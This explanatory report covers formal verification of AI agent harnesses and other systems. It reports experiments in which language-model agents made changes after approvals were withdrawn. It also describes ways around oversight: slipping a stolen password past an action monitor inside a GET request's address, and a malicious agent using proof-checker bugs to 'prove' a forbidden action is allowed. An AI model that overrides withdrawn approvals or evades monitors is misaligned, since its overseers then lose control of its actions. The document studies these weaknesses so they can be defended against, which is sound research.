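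*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a bug that shows the danger of relying on an untested axiom. The bug was in a Lean function that extracts part of a string. For one byte at an enormous position, the function's logical definition gave the empty string, but its compiled version returned the entire string. Combining the two results gave a contradiction, which was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. An axiom audit would have rejected the proof, since `#print axioms` listed the axiom from `native_decide`.

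A kernel bug is worse because the list of axioms can show no problem even when the proof is invalid. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. The proof exploited a missing check in how the kernel handled certain recursive types. Jonathan Brossard used the same bug to prove 0 = 1, and Lean reported that the theorem depended on no axioms (Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*).

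Independent checkers are a defence against such bugs. Lean (2026) lists several, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. Yet the Collatz proof also passed nanoda. According to an account quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel omitted, but a version from a week earlier had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design. A second checker is therefore most useful if someone else wrote it independently and users keep it up to date.

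The Lean developers released a fix on 28 July, the day they received the report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug could mislead even comparator. A release six days earlier had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). In August, *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) listed several more kernel fixes, including one for a bug that affected comparator users who did not also run an external checker. People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, as Paulson notes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*

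These bugs matter most if someone has a reason to cheat, or if a model searches hard for any proof the checker will accept. The Collatz proof depended on sending an ill-formed type directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally catches the mistake. An honest author is unlikely to do this by accident, but could easily add a wrong axiom, since that takes only one line of code and an idea that seems plausible.

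Bugs in Lean's runtime, the code that supports compiled programs while they run, affect the behaviour of verified software. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an AI agent tested a verified compression program with over 105 million runs on automatically generated inputs. It found a memory error in the runtime but none in the program's own Lean code. It also found that a small malicious file could crash the program's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. Lean's developers fixed the runtime error in April 2026, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.1* (2026).

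### Consistent, informative and false

Assumptions can pass every one of these tests and still be false of the system they describe. *Algebraic World Model* (2026), which concerns proofs about models of games, measured this by introducing errors on purpose. It compared a checker written in Python with a procedure that uses Lean and a separate audit of the theorem statements:

| Deliberate error | Python checker | Lean and statement audit |
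|---|---|---|
| Invalid proof certificate | Found 12 of 12 | Found 12 of 12 |
| Python and Lean models differ | Found 0 of 3 | Found 3 of 3 |
| Reversed bound | Found 0 of 3 | Found 3 of 3 |
| Vacuous theorem | Found 0 of 6 | Found 6 of 6 |
| Wrong rule in the model of the game | Found none | Found none |
| Theorem about the wrong goal or model version | Found none | Found none |

Lean and the audit found every error that invalidated a proof, made a theorem empty, or made two formal descriptions disagree, but they found none of the wrong rules, because a model with a wrong rule is still a valid model of a different game. *PerMIT* (2026), which verifies a way of protecting an agent's memory, has the same limit because the kernel does not check whether the model matches a deployed harness.

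`SessionSystem` could fail in this way too. Suppose a harness retries failed calls to the language model and doesn't count the retries. The structure still has an instance and a non-instance, `no_endless_run` is still a theorem, and its list of axioms is unchanged. But if the provider's service goes down, the session can retry for as long as the outage lasts. The harness's log would show the mistake as repeated calls with the same number of steps left.

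## What has been machine-checked about language-model agents?

The Agent Manifesto describes agents in general terms. Other projects from 2026 used Lean to prove properties of particular mechanisms for running them. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the steps of a written plan fit together. David and colleagues filter the actions of agents that look for security vulnerabilities, and Ciliberto and colleagues require a proof with every tool call. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses approvals that no longer apply when the agent acts on them, and *PerMIT* addresses malicious text in an agent's long-term memory.

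Four of these projects prove that a harness has some property whatever the model does, while Wang and colleagues assume that the model can carry out each step of the plan. None of the projects proves that a language model behaves well.

| Project | Definitions | Main assumptions | Main result | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Plans, with conditions before and after each step | The model can achieve each step's result | The steps of a plan fit together | Success rates of plans that pass and fail the check |
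| David and colleagues | Contracts about observable actions, and a filter | The filter sees every relevant action and records it correctly | The actions that get through satisfy the contract | None |
| Santos-Grueiro | Approvals, versions and changes to data | Issuers of approvals are honest, and no change bypasses the check | Every change has one complete, current approval | Unauthorised changes with and without the check, and delays |
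| Ciliberto and colleagues | Contracts, and models of what tools can do | The models cover the tools' real behaviour, and the harness isolates the agent | The contract holds at every moment | None; a worked example about travel |
| *PerMIT* | Operations on memory, and a confirmation gate | Whatever the gate approves is trustworthy | Unapproved text cannot reach a sensitive tool | Success rates of attacks, and the usefulness of shared memory |

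### Do the steps of a plan fit together?

Wang and colleagues check plans called workflows. Each step has an instruction for the language model, a list of variables the step reads and a list of variables it writes. The check has three layers.

The first layer covers the workflow's structure, such as whether each variable exists by the time a step reads it. In one example, four searches run in parallel and a later step is meant to merge their results. The check fails because nothing passes the results out of the parallel branches.

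The second layer covers what the variables contain. Each step has preconditions, which must hold before it runs, and postconditions, which should hold afterwards. The workflow passes if every step's preconditions follow from the postconditions of earlier steps. In another example, one step produces a list of `snippets`, each with a text and a source, but the step that writes the answer expects `passages` with page numbers and a `summary`. Lean reports the mismatch before anyone runs the agent.

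The third layer searches a finished run for the step that went wrong. Lean or a Python program checks the postconditions that have exact definitions, and a language model judges the others.

The second layer needs an assumption about the language model, because a postcondition is only what a step should achieve. The paper's appendix prints this assumption as an axiom, given here with shorter names for its variables:

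```lean
axiom llmExecAxiom (node : SemanticWorkflowNode) (env : SemanticEnv)
    (pre : node.precond env) : ∃ env', node.postcond env env'
```

An environment, `env`, gives the value of each variable. According to its description, the axiom means that the model does what its instruction specifies if the preconditions hold. But the formula requires only that some environment `env'` satisfies the postcondition, and it includes no model. If the postcondition is that `answer` contains a valid list, one can write down an environment where it does. The axiom is then provable and adds nothing, like the Agent Manifesto's `session_bounded`.

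If no environment satisfies the postcondition, the axiom is false. The type of steps allows such postconditions, so the axiom leads to a contradiction:

```lean
theorem contradiction : False := by
  obtain ⟨_, h⟩ := llmExecAxiom
    { baseNode := default
      precond := fun _ => True
      postcond := fun _ _ => False }
    (fun _ => none) trivial
  exact h
```

The contradiction is a new deduction from the printed definitions, which may differ from those in the project's repository. It would make any theorem that depends on the axiom uninformative, but it probably doesn't affect the verdicts on individual workflows. For a failed check, Wang and colleagues print a list of missing conditions, which a program can find by comparing preconditions with earlier postconditions.

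A better assumption would use a relation `Runs node env env'`, meaning that running the step `node` in `env` can result in `env'`. For the steps of one workflow, it would require every such `env'` to satisfy the postcondition. A single run in which the model returned badly formatted data would refute this assumption, and the third layer already checks for such runs.

### Do workflows that pass the check work better?

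Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write workflows for two benchmarks, along with the conditions for each step. One benchmark was a set of 50 hard software problems from SWE-Bench-Verified, each of which would typically take a human engineer more than an hour. The other was a set of 100 multiple-choice questions about AI papers from ELAIP-Bench. For each benchmark, they picked at random three workflows that passed the second layer and three that failed, and ran all six with five models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with 95% intervals for the gap:

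| Model | Software: pass / fail | Gap | Papers: pass / fail | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 / 50.0 | 12.7 (5.3 to 20.7) | 32.0 / 20.3 | 11.7 (5.0 to 18.7) |
| GLM-5 | 58.0 / 50.7 | 7.3 (0.7 to 14.0) | 37.3 / 25.0 | 12.3 (6.3 to 18.3) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61.3 / 46.0 | 15.3 (6.0 to 24.7) | 36.0 / 28.3 | 7.7 (1.3 to 14.0) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60.0 / 32.7 | 27.3 (18.7 to 36.0) | 35.7 / 27.3 | 8.3 (2.3 to 14.3) |
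| Qwen-3.5-27B | 49.3 / 38.0 | 11.3 (2.7 to 20.0) | 42.0 / 36.7 | 5.3 (−0.3 to 10.7) |
| Average | 58.3 / 43.5 | 14.8 (10.0 to 19.6) | 36.6 / 27.5 | 9.1 (5.7 to 13.1) |

Wang and colleagues report a gap of 10.83 points for GLM-5 on the paper questions, but their two percentages differ by 12.33 points, and the larger figure is consistent with their average.

All the workflows were tested on the same problems, so the ones that passed the check did not have easier tasks. They may still have been better for reasons unrelated to the defects the check found. A model that writes a careful workflow probably avoids mismatched variables and also gives clearer instructions.

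The intervals also make the result look more certain than it is. They come from a paired bootstrap, which recalculates the gap many times on random resamples of the results. The pairing suggests that it resampled problems, not workflows. But the claim is about workflows in general, and each benchmark has only three that pass the check and three that fail. If passing had nothing to do with quality, the three passing workflows would still be the best three of the six 1 time in 20. Running the same six with more models doesn't change this. Wang and colleagues did repeat the paper-reading test with six new workflows written by GPT-5.4, but ran them only with GLM-5. Passing workflows scored 40.7% and failing ones 29.0%.

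Repairing a failed workflow is a better test, because most of the workflow stays the same. In one software workflow, each step ran without the conversation history, although later instructions relied on earlier findings. Giving the steps that history raised the number of problems solved from 26 to 31 out of 50 with GPT-5.2, and from 24 to 30 with GLM-5. Either gain could be luck, since the difference between two independent runs on 50 problems has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A repair to a paper-reading workflow had a larger effect. The original workflow judged each answer option but did not pass its reasons to the final step. Passing them on raised GLM-5's score from 22% to 43%.

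The third layer's findings also seem to help repair failed runs. On 20 paper questions that the models had first got wrong, revisions guided by these findings solved about 22% on average, compared with 15% for revisions by a language model without them.

The researchers chose some conditions as advice about good workflows, not as requirements of logic. One is that an agent should judge each option in a multiple-choice question independently. A workflow violated it because its steps shared a conversation history, so the verdict on option A could influence the verdict on option D. When Wang and colleagues dropped the conditions that apply to a workflow as a whole, the number of failing paper-reading workflows fell from 21 to 8 out of 40. Much of the gap on that benchmark may therefore show that the advice was good.

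Lean applies the advice consistently, which a language model may not. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to grade the six software workflows from similar descriptions, it gave the three failing ones an average score of 5.7 and the three passing ones 3.3.

### From a written rule to a formula

Before Lean can check a workflow or a contract, it needs the wording translated into formal conditions. Wang and colleagues had a language model do the translation, then reviewed the results for all 12 workflows in their main experiments. Of 1,460 conditions, 36 were wrong, 34 of them because they were too permissive. Correcting the errors did not change any verdict.

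This error rate is low, but 158 of the conditions have no exact definition. One such condition is that a run contains enough evidence that a bug fix is complete. A language model has to judge these conditions even if the translation is perfect.

David and colleagues start from an instruction to test all subdomains of example.com with at most 10,000 HTTP requests, all GET or HEAD. This leaves open what the agent should do when a subdomain leads to another company's server or to a private address inside the client's network, or when a page redirects the agent to a different domain. They turn the rule into a list of permitted addresses and ports, with a fixed policy for subdomains that lead elsewhere. The harness checks each redirect as a new request. Such agreements often also specify the dates of the test, which the formal contract cannot express.

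Some phrases have no obvious formula, such as "a hotel that suits a family". Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an expert, for instance a particular model with a fixed prompt, and agree in advance to treat its verdict as the truth. In their travel example, the agent may book only hotels that the expert has rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent works for a travel agency that earns commission from one hotel, and the expert gives that hotel a 5. If the agent asks again, the harness returns the recorded rating. The agent can prove that a booking respects the contract only if the recorded rating is at least 7. The proof doesn't check whether the expert rates hotels well.

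### A filter that works for any rule

A contract in David and colleagues' system sets out which targets an agent may contact, which kinds of action it may take, how much of each resource it may use, and where it may send which data. A program that they call a monitor compares each proposed action with the contract and with the actions so far, and either allows or blocks it. Their main theorem is that the allowed actions always satisfy the contract. The argument is short enough to give here in simplified form:

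```lean
-- The actions that get through, given those already allowed
def run {E : Type} (adm : List E → E → Bool) : List E → List E → List E
  | kept, [] => kept
  | kept, e :: es =>
    if adm kept e then run adm (kept ++ [e]) es else run adm kept es

-- Each action was permissible when it happened
inductive Ok {E : Type} (adm : List E → E → Bool) : List E → Prop
  | nil : Ok adm []
  | snoc {t : List E} {e : E} :
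      Ok adm t → adm t e = true → Ok adm (t ++ [e])

theorem run_ok {E : Type} (adm : List E → E → Bool) (proposed : List E) :
    ∀ kept, Ok adm kept → Ok adm (run adm kept proposed) := by
  induction proposed with
  | nil => intro kept h; simpa [run] using h
  | cons e es ih =>
    intro kept h
    simp only [run]
    split
    · rename_i ha
      exact ih (kept ++ [e]) (.snoc h ha)
    · exact ih kept h
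```

Like the earlier budget result, the theorem holds for every policy, because the list `proposed` can be anything. It also holds for every rule `adm`, including one that permits everything. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the filter applies its rule correctly. Any protection depends on the choice of rule and on how the filter connects to the real system.

David and colleagues state three obligations for this connection:

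- The monitor receives a correct record of every relevant action.
- No action takes place before the monitor has decided, or after it has refused.
- The record lists every disclosure of data that the contract should control.

They leave these to whoever deploys the system, and even the first can be difficult. A monitor in the operating system can detect which server an agent contacts, but encryption hides whether the request is a GET, which the example contract permits, or a POST, which it doesn't. The monitor therefore has to intercept requests before encryption, for example in the tool that sends them.

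The obligation about disclosures can fail on its own. The record of a web request contains the server, port, method and size, but not the rest of the web address. An agent could put a stolen password in the address of a GET request to api.example.com, and the monitor would allow the request unless the tool had declared the disclosure. An attacker could well exploit this if, as David and colleagues assume, the website under test may be hostile and record everything it receives.

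The paper's table of Lean results has 14 entries, some of which have very little content. One is that the monitor gives equal results for equal inputs, which is true of any function. Another is that if a finite sequence of actions violates the contract, then so does some initial part of it. As printed, this is true of any property, because the initial part can be the entire sequence. A more informative result would be that once a sequence violates the contract, no later action can repair it. This also follows from the paper's definitions, because an action that was impermissible when it happened remains impermissible.

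David and colleagues also state that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when the rule depends only on what the monitor can observe and any sequence of actions that violates it does so within finitely many steps. However, their Lean theorem assumes both directions of this equivalence, so it contributes almost nothing itself. They acknowledge this and leave it to others to prove both directions for a given monitor.

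Another of their results explains why the filter has to operate while the agent is running. If tools may be arbitrary programs, no program can inspect each new tool in advance and always decide correctly whether it could ever attempt a forbidden action. For any program M, one can build a tool that runs M and attempts a forbidden action only if M finishes. Deciding whether that tool could attempt the action would therefore reveal whether M ever finishes, which no algorithm can determine for all programs. Here too, Lean checks only part of the argument. The theorem assumes that a suitable translation from programs to tools exists, and the paper describes the translation in prose.

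### Valid parts of different approvals

A contract fixed in advance is not enough if people approve actions one at a time and can change their minds. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories for three agent products, all describing faults the vendors have since fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running a command with arguments it had not shown the user. In the other five, an approval remained in force after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting the script the user had approved. These numbers don't show how common the problem is, and 13 of the advisories concern a single product.

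Santos-Grueiro requires every change to have one complete and current approval. Checking the parts of an approval separately can give the wrong answer, as in this example:

1. A person gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket, which is at version 7.
2. Somebody edits the ticket, which is now at version 8.
3. The person gives approval 4 for version 8, and later withdraws it.

Approval 3 is still active but is for an old version of the ticket, while approval 4 is for the current version but is no longer active. A harness that checks separately for an active approval and for an approval of the current version would find both and make the change, even though no active approval covers the current version.

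A harness should require all parts of a single approval to be valid. The faulty harness requires only that each part be valid in some approval, so it can accept parts taken from different approvals. Santos-Grueiro's harness prevents this by requiring every part to carry the identifier of its approval. A proof checked in Lean shows that any approval this harness accepts is active and was given for the current version.

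This result requires that issuers never reuse an identifier and always record the right version with each approval. Santos-Grueiro shows that both conditions are necessary, since the harness can accept an invalid mixture of approvals if either one fails. Other counterexamples cover a change that bypasses the check and a policy that omits a relevant fact. Someone who wants to deploy the harness can learn from them which failures would make the theorem inapplicable. The mixture of approvals is a constructed case, and none of the 17 advisories describes one.

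The rules in *PerMIT* permit a similar mixture by design. Once a user confirms a value for use with a particular tool, the confirmation remains valid for that value and tool, regardless of the task or the call's other arguments. Suppose a user has confirmed sending a contract to a lawyer and a medical record to a doctor with the same email tool. The agent could then send the medical record to the lawyer without asking again. This is consistent with the integrity theorem, which covers each argument separately.

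### Malicious text in memory

An agent that keeps memories between sessions can keep instructions that an attacker hid in a web page. In *PerMIT*, text from web pages, files and tools goes into an untrusted part of memory. The language model that plans and acts cannot read this text. It receives only a handle, a label that stands for the text, and must go through a confirmation gate to use the text itself. The gate shows the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction to a person, another language model or both. A separate model can search the untrusted memory but has no tools.

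The paper has two main theorems. One is that every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something that the gate approved, word for word, for that tool. The other is about influence on the agent's behaviour. It compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, in which the user types the same things but the untrusted memory may differ in any way. Let DT be everything the gate displays together with the decisions made there, and let Beh be everything the agent does. Then

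DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

Untrusted text can therefore affect the agent only if it makes a difference at the gate. This is a version of noninterference that handles the randomness of language models by comparing runs that use the same random numbers. It holds for any strategy the agent might have for using the memory.

The theorem gives no protection once the displays differ. If a malicious note appears at the gate and the user approves it, the note may change everything the agent does afterwards. The system's security therefore depends on the decisions at the gate, which the proofs take as given. The experiments provide some evidence about those decisions. On Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks that plant text in memory for a later session, no attack succeeded when language models made the decisions.

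Lean checks both theorems for a single user. The paper also proposes a memory shared by many users, in which text becomes available without further confirmation once enough of them approve it. The researchers support this proposal with proofs on paper and a simulation of five billion attempts to get malicious text accepted. They conclude that a larger community lowers the risk without giving each user more to check, under assumptions about how accurate the reviewers are and how many identities an attacker controls. An attacker who can create accounts freely might violate the assumption about identities. The Lean files are available only on request until publication, so most readers cannot yet run `#print axioms` on the theorems.

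### Changes between the check and the action

An approval can be valid when a harness checks it and invalid a moment later. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the service that makes a change repeats the check and makes the change in one indivisible step, so nothing can happen between the two. The main Lean theorem states that, in runs of any length in which approvals come and go, every change the service records had a complete and valid approval at the moment it happened.

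One service can do this only if it has both the approval and the data. If different services hold them, the approval service issues a reservation, which permits one exact change, works once and expires. Withdrawing the approval after that may not stop the change, because the reservation remains usable. If the reservation is valid for time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the change happens at most τ + 2ε after the reservation is issued. For a 10-second reservation and clocks accurate to a thousandth of a second, the limit is 10.002 seconds.

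Ciliberto and colleagues' harness, the Airlock, keeps reading the state of the world while the agent prepares a call and while the Airlock checks the agent's proof. The agent chooses a number n and must prove that the call would respect the contract even after up to n further rounds of change in the world. If more than n rounds pass, the Airlock refuses to make the call.

For example, suppose a contract limits spending to €2,000, the agent has already spent €900, and a hotel costs €1,050. According to the model of the booking site, the price may rise by up to €10 in each round, but not during the booking itself. With n = 5, the total is at most 900 + 1,050 + 50 = €2,000, so the agent can prove that the booking stays within the limit. With n = 6, the total might be €2,010, so no valid proof exists. A small n makes the proof easier to find but leaves less time to check it. If the real price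 can rise faster than the model allows, the agent may overspend even with a correct proof.

Ciliberto and colleagues' guarantee covers malicious agents, which write the proofs themselves, so bugs in the proof checker are more dangerous here than in ordinary mathematics. A bug like the one behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture could let an agent "prove" that it may send a passport to any address. The Airlock blocks simpler tricks by formulating the statement to be proved, rather than leaving that to the agent, and by accepting no added axioms. Ciliberto and colleagues also suggest using several independent checkers.

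### How differently do models behave?

Four of the five projects avoid assumptions about the policy, and Santos-Grueiro's experiments suggest that this is wise. Five models worked on 18 tasks with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each task, somebody withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. In some runs the agent received no signal, in some it received a notice, and in others it had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how many of 36 runs in each group ended with an unauthorised change when the harness did not prevent it:

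| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The numbers for Claude Fable 5 are smaller because its provider refused many of the requests. Most of Qwen's failures after a notice happened because it had submitted the change before the notice could arrive.

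The assumption that agents respect withdrawn approvals would have been false for every model here, though how badly it failed depended on the model and on details of the setup. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool in 34 of 36 runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 used it in only 12. A proof that relied on this assumption would need new evidence for each model and interface.

With the protected harness, no unauthorised change went through for any model. But this is not independent evidence for the theorem, since the harness and the program that labelled the results apply the same rule. Santos-Grueiro also timed the harness against a more direct program that applied the same policy to the same evidence. On average, the harness was less than a millisecond slower in an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

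The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any work gets done. When 16 processes prepared changes to the same item at once, only one succeeded, because its change gave the item a new version and made the other 15 approvals out of date.

The running services are Python programs, and Santos-Grueiro says nobody has proved that they behave like the Lean model. The two prototypes with separate approval and data services also don't meet the condition that issuers record the right version with each approval. They take the version from another source, so the theorem about reservations applies to them but the stronger one about current versions does not.

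## How do proofs about robots, vehicles and neural networks treat what they cannot model?

Proofs about language-model agents can cover every possible policy, which avoids having to describe the agent's own. Researchers who verify robots and vehicles similarly cannot describe the physical world in full. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) point out in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that designers of ordinary software know how the machine it runs on behaves, whereas designers of robots know the environment only in part. A theorem about a robot therefore establishes that, if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the robot's behaviour meets the requirements.

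Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, survey formal methods for these robots, from model checking and proof assistants to monitors that check a robot while it runs. They argue that testing and simulation alone cannot show that a robot is correct. Their shorter *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019) mentions work based on the survey that recommends combining several methods. This makes sense for a robot with a planner, a motor controller and an image classifier, because each part has different unknowns.

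### Correct decisions from possibly false beliefs

Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster verify rational agents, which are programs that choose actions by applying explicit rules to stored beliefs and goals. A belief here is an entry in the program's memory, such as "another aircraft is approaching". They check what the agent decides given its beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are true. Webster, Fisher and other colleagues applied this approach to unmanned aircraft and the rules of the air. One rule is that an aircraft meeting another head-on must turn right. The property to verify is roughly that whenever the agent believes another aircraft is approaching head-on, it decides to turn right.

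In the terms of requirements engineering, the argument has three parts:

- K: when an aircraft approaches head-on, the agent comes to believe this in time.
- S: whenever the agent believes this, it decides to turn right.
- R: when an aircraft approaches head-on, the agent decides to turn right in time.

Verification establishes S, while K needs evidence about the radar and cameras. Russell and colleagues describe this approach as a practical way to avoid modelling the real environment. It also lets accident investigators look up what the agent believed and see whether its information or its decision was wrong.

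A model checker can establish S without a model of the sky by allowing every combination of sensor reports at every step and following all the decisions that result. This over-approximates the environment, because some combinations never occur. Ten yes-or-no reports have 1,024 combinations at each step, so engineers may want to exclude the impossible ones to save time. But each exclusion adds an assumption about the world. For example, although an aircraft cannot be on the runway and at cruising altitude at once, a faulty sensor could report that it is.

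Alexander Birch Jensen has brought agents of this kind into a proof assistant by formalising the agent language GOAL in Isabelle/HOL. The state of a GOAL agent consists of its beliefs and its goals, and GOAL removes a goal once the agent believes it has achieved it. One can therefore prove that an agent never has a goal it believes it has already achieved. A simplified version in Lean is:

```lean
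structure AgentState (P : Type) where
  believes : P → Prop
  wants : P → Prop

-- Adopt new beliefs and drop the goals they describe as achieved
def revise {P : Type} (s : AgentState P) (new : P → Prop) : AgentState P where
  believes := new
  wants := fun p => s.wants p ∧ ¬ new p

theorem no_achieved_goal {P : Type} (s : AgentState P) (new : P → Prop)
    (p : P) (h : (revise s new).wants p) : ¬ (revise s new).believes p := by
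  have h' : s.wants p ∧ ¬ new p := h
  exact h'.2
```

The theorem holds for any new beliefs, including false ones. If a robot drops a block on the way but believes it has delivered the block, it abandons the goal, as the theorem requires.

Even an agent with true beliefs can behave badly if its goal is wrong. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will keep dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. The goal should have been a clean floor, but a proof that the robot pursues its stated goal would not reveal this mistake.

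The approach also needs beliefs that a proof can refer to. A rational agent stores its beliefs as separate entries, but a language model has no such list. A harness does keep some records like these, such as a record that a person has approved a change, and a proof can start from those.

### A car that has to stop in time

A proof that a car stops before an obstacle needs some physics as well as the car's decisions. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for systems that combine the two, and KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for it. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) gives the usual form of a theorem:

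A → [α*] S.

Here α stands for one pass through the control loop, including the car's movement until its next decision, and the star means any number of passes. If A is true at the start, then S is true after any number of passes.

For example, suppose that a car is driving towards a stationary obstacle. Every half second, its controller chooses either to brake, which lowers the speed by 5 m/s each second, or to accelerate, which raises it by 2 m/s each second. Let v be the speed, d the distance to the obstacle and b the braking power, here 5 m/s². The car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which at 20 m/s (72 km/h) is 400/10 = 40 metres. It can therefore stop in time as long as

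v² ≤ 2bd.

The proof has to show that neither choice makes this condition false:

1. While the car brakes, d falls at rate v and v falls at rate b. So 2bd falls at rate 2bv, and v² also falls at rate 2bv. The difference between them stays the same, and the condition remains true.
2. If the car accelerates from 20 m/s for half a second, it covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 44.1 metres to stop. The controller may therefore accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres away.

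If the controller brakes whenever the second check fails, the car never hits the obstacle. The same proof works with symbols in place of the numbers, so it covers all speeds.

The proof assumes that the brakes work as modelled. Suppose rain reduces the car's maximum deceleration to 4 m/s², so it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the controller starts to brake 45 metres from the obstacle, which is enough according to the model, the car hits it at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). The theorem is still correct, but it is about a model that no longer describes the car. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) states that a safety proof about a model implies the safety of the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate.

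### Checking the model while the car drives

Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed ModelPlex to find out during operation whether a model still fits. It derives a run-time check, called a monitor, from the verified model:

1. Engineers prove A → [α*] S for their model.
2. ModelPlex takes a single pass α and forms the condition that the model allows the change the car has just measured. If x stands for the old values and x⁺ for the new ones, the condition is that at least one run of α leads from x to x⁺.
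3. A theorem prover rewrites this condition as plain arithmetic on the measured values and proves that the rewriting is correct.
4. The car's computer evaluates the arithmetic after each pass.
5. If the condition is false, the car has done something the model does not allow, and a fallback such as emergency braking takes over.

Checking each pass separately is enough, because if every pass fits α, the whole journey is a run of α*. The theorem covers that run as long as A was true at the start.

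Such a monitor can also check a decision before the car carries it out. Suppose a neural network drives the car and proposes to accelerate when the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 50 metres from the obstacle. The monitor rejects this because the distance is below 54.35 metres, and the car brakes instead. Nobody has to verify the network, because the result holds for every policy, as in the earlier budget proof. Here, though, the result also depends on the physics. An older technique, Simplex, safeguards an untrusted controller in a similar way. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, ModelPlex differs in that its monitors come from the verified model with a proof of correctness and check the whole model as well as the controls.

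In the braking example, the monitor can watch the assumption about braking power. Real brakes never deliver exactly 5 m/s², so suppose the model allows any braking power of at least that much. The first step of the proof still works, since stronger braking only makes v² fall faster. In half a second of braking, the speed then has to fall by at least 2.5 m/s:

| Road | Speed before | Speed after 0.5 s | Fall in speed | Does it fit the model? |
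|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 20 m/s | 17.5 m/s | 2.5 m/s | Yes |
| Wet | 20 m/s | 18 m/s | 2 m/s | No |

This warning comes in time only if the car began to brake far enough from the obstacle. On the wet road, the car covers 9.5 metres during the first half second and needs another 40.5 metres to stop. If it began to brake 60 metres from the obstacle, it has 50.5 metres left and will stop in time. But if it began 45 metres away, it has only 35.5 metres left, and no fallback that uses the same brakes can prevent the crash.

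The monitor also provides no information about the brakes until the car uses them, because an accelerating car's movements fit the model whether or not the brakes work. Designers could have the car brake lightly from time to time as a test. Or they could assume a braking power of 4 m/s² from the start, which is a weaker assumption but makes the car keep a longer distance. Similarly, a log in which no session has reached its deadline is no evidence that the operating system kills processes at their deadlines, so a team might regularly start a dummy process that is meant to run past its deadline.

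Sensor errors make the comparison harder, and *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* extends ModelPlex to systems that sensors can observe only in part. If each speed reading may be off by up to 0.1 m/s, the true drop in speed on the wet road could be as much as 2.2 m/s, which is still below 2.5 m/s, so the brakes must be weaker than the model allows. If readings may be off by up to 0.3 m/s, the true drop could be 2.6 m/s, and the measurements are consistent with the model.

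All these checks use the measured distance d to the obstacle. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, there is no measurement to check.

### Bounds on a neural network's output

Cars often use neural networks to detect pedestrians. Such a network is not opaque in the sense of the earlier proofs, because its builders have every number in it. What they do not know is which inputs it will receive. Verification tools therefore prove a claim about every input in some region X:

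for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

Here f is the network and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. Typically, X contains every picture one can make from a given photograph by changing each pixel slightly, and the claim is that the network classifies them all correctly.

Testing cannot establish this, because the region contains far too many pictures. Instead, the tools calculate bounds. A very small network shows how:

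f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x).

Suppose that x can be anything from 0 to 1, and the claim is that f(x) is at most 1.5. Each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2, which is too weak to prove the claim. Splitting the range in half gives tighter bounds. If x is at most 0.5, the first term is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1. If x is at least 0.5, the first term is at most 1 and the second at most 0.5. The sum is at most 1.5 in both halves, so the claim is true.

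The first attempt failed because it treated the two terms as independent, although they cannot both be 1 for the same x. This is also over-approximation, but here the function is fully known and is just too complicated to calculate exactly for all inputs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools combine such splitting with linear bounds, which keep track of how the terms depend on x. In this example, a linear bound would give x + (1 − x) = 1 without splitting.

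### How large a network can be verified?

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. For each problem, a tool has to prove a claim or find an input that refutes it before time runs out. The table shows some results of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner in 2025:

| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
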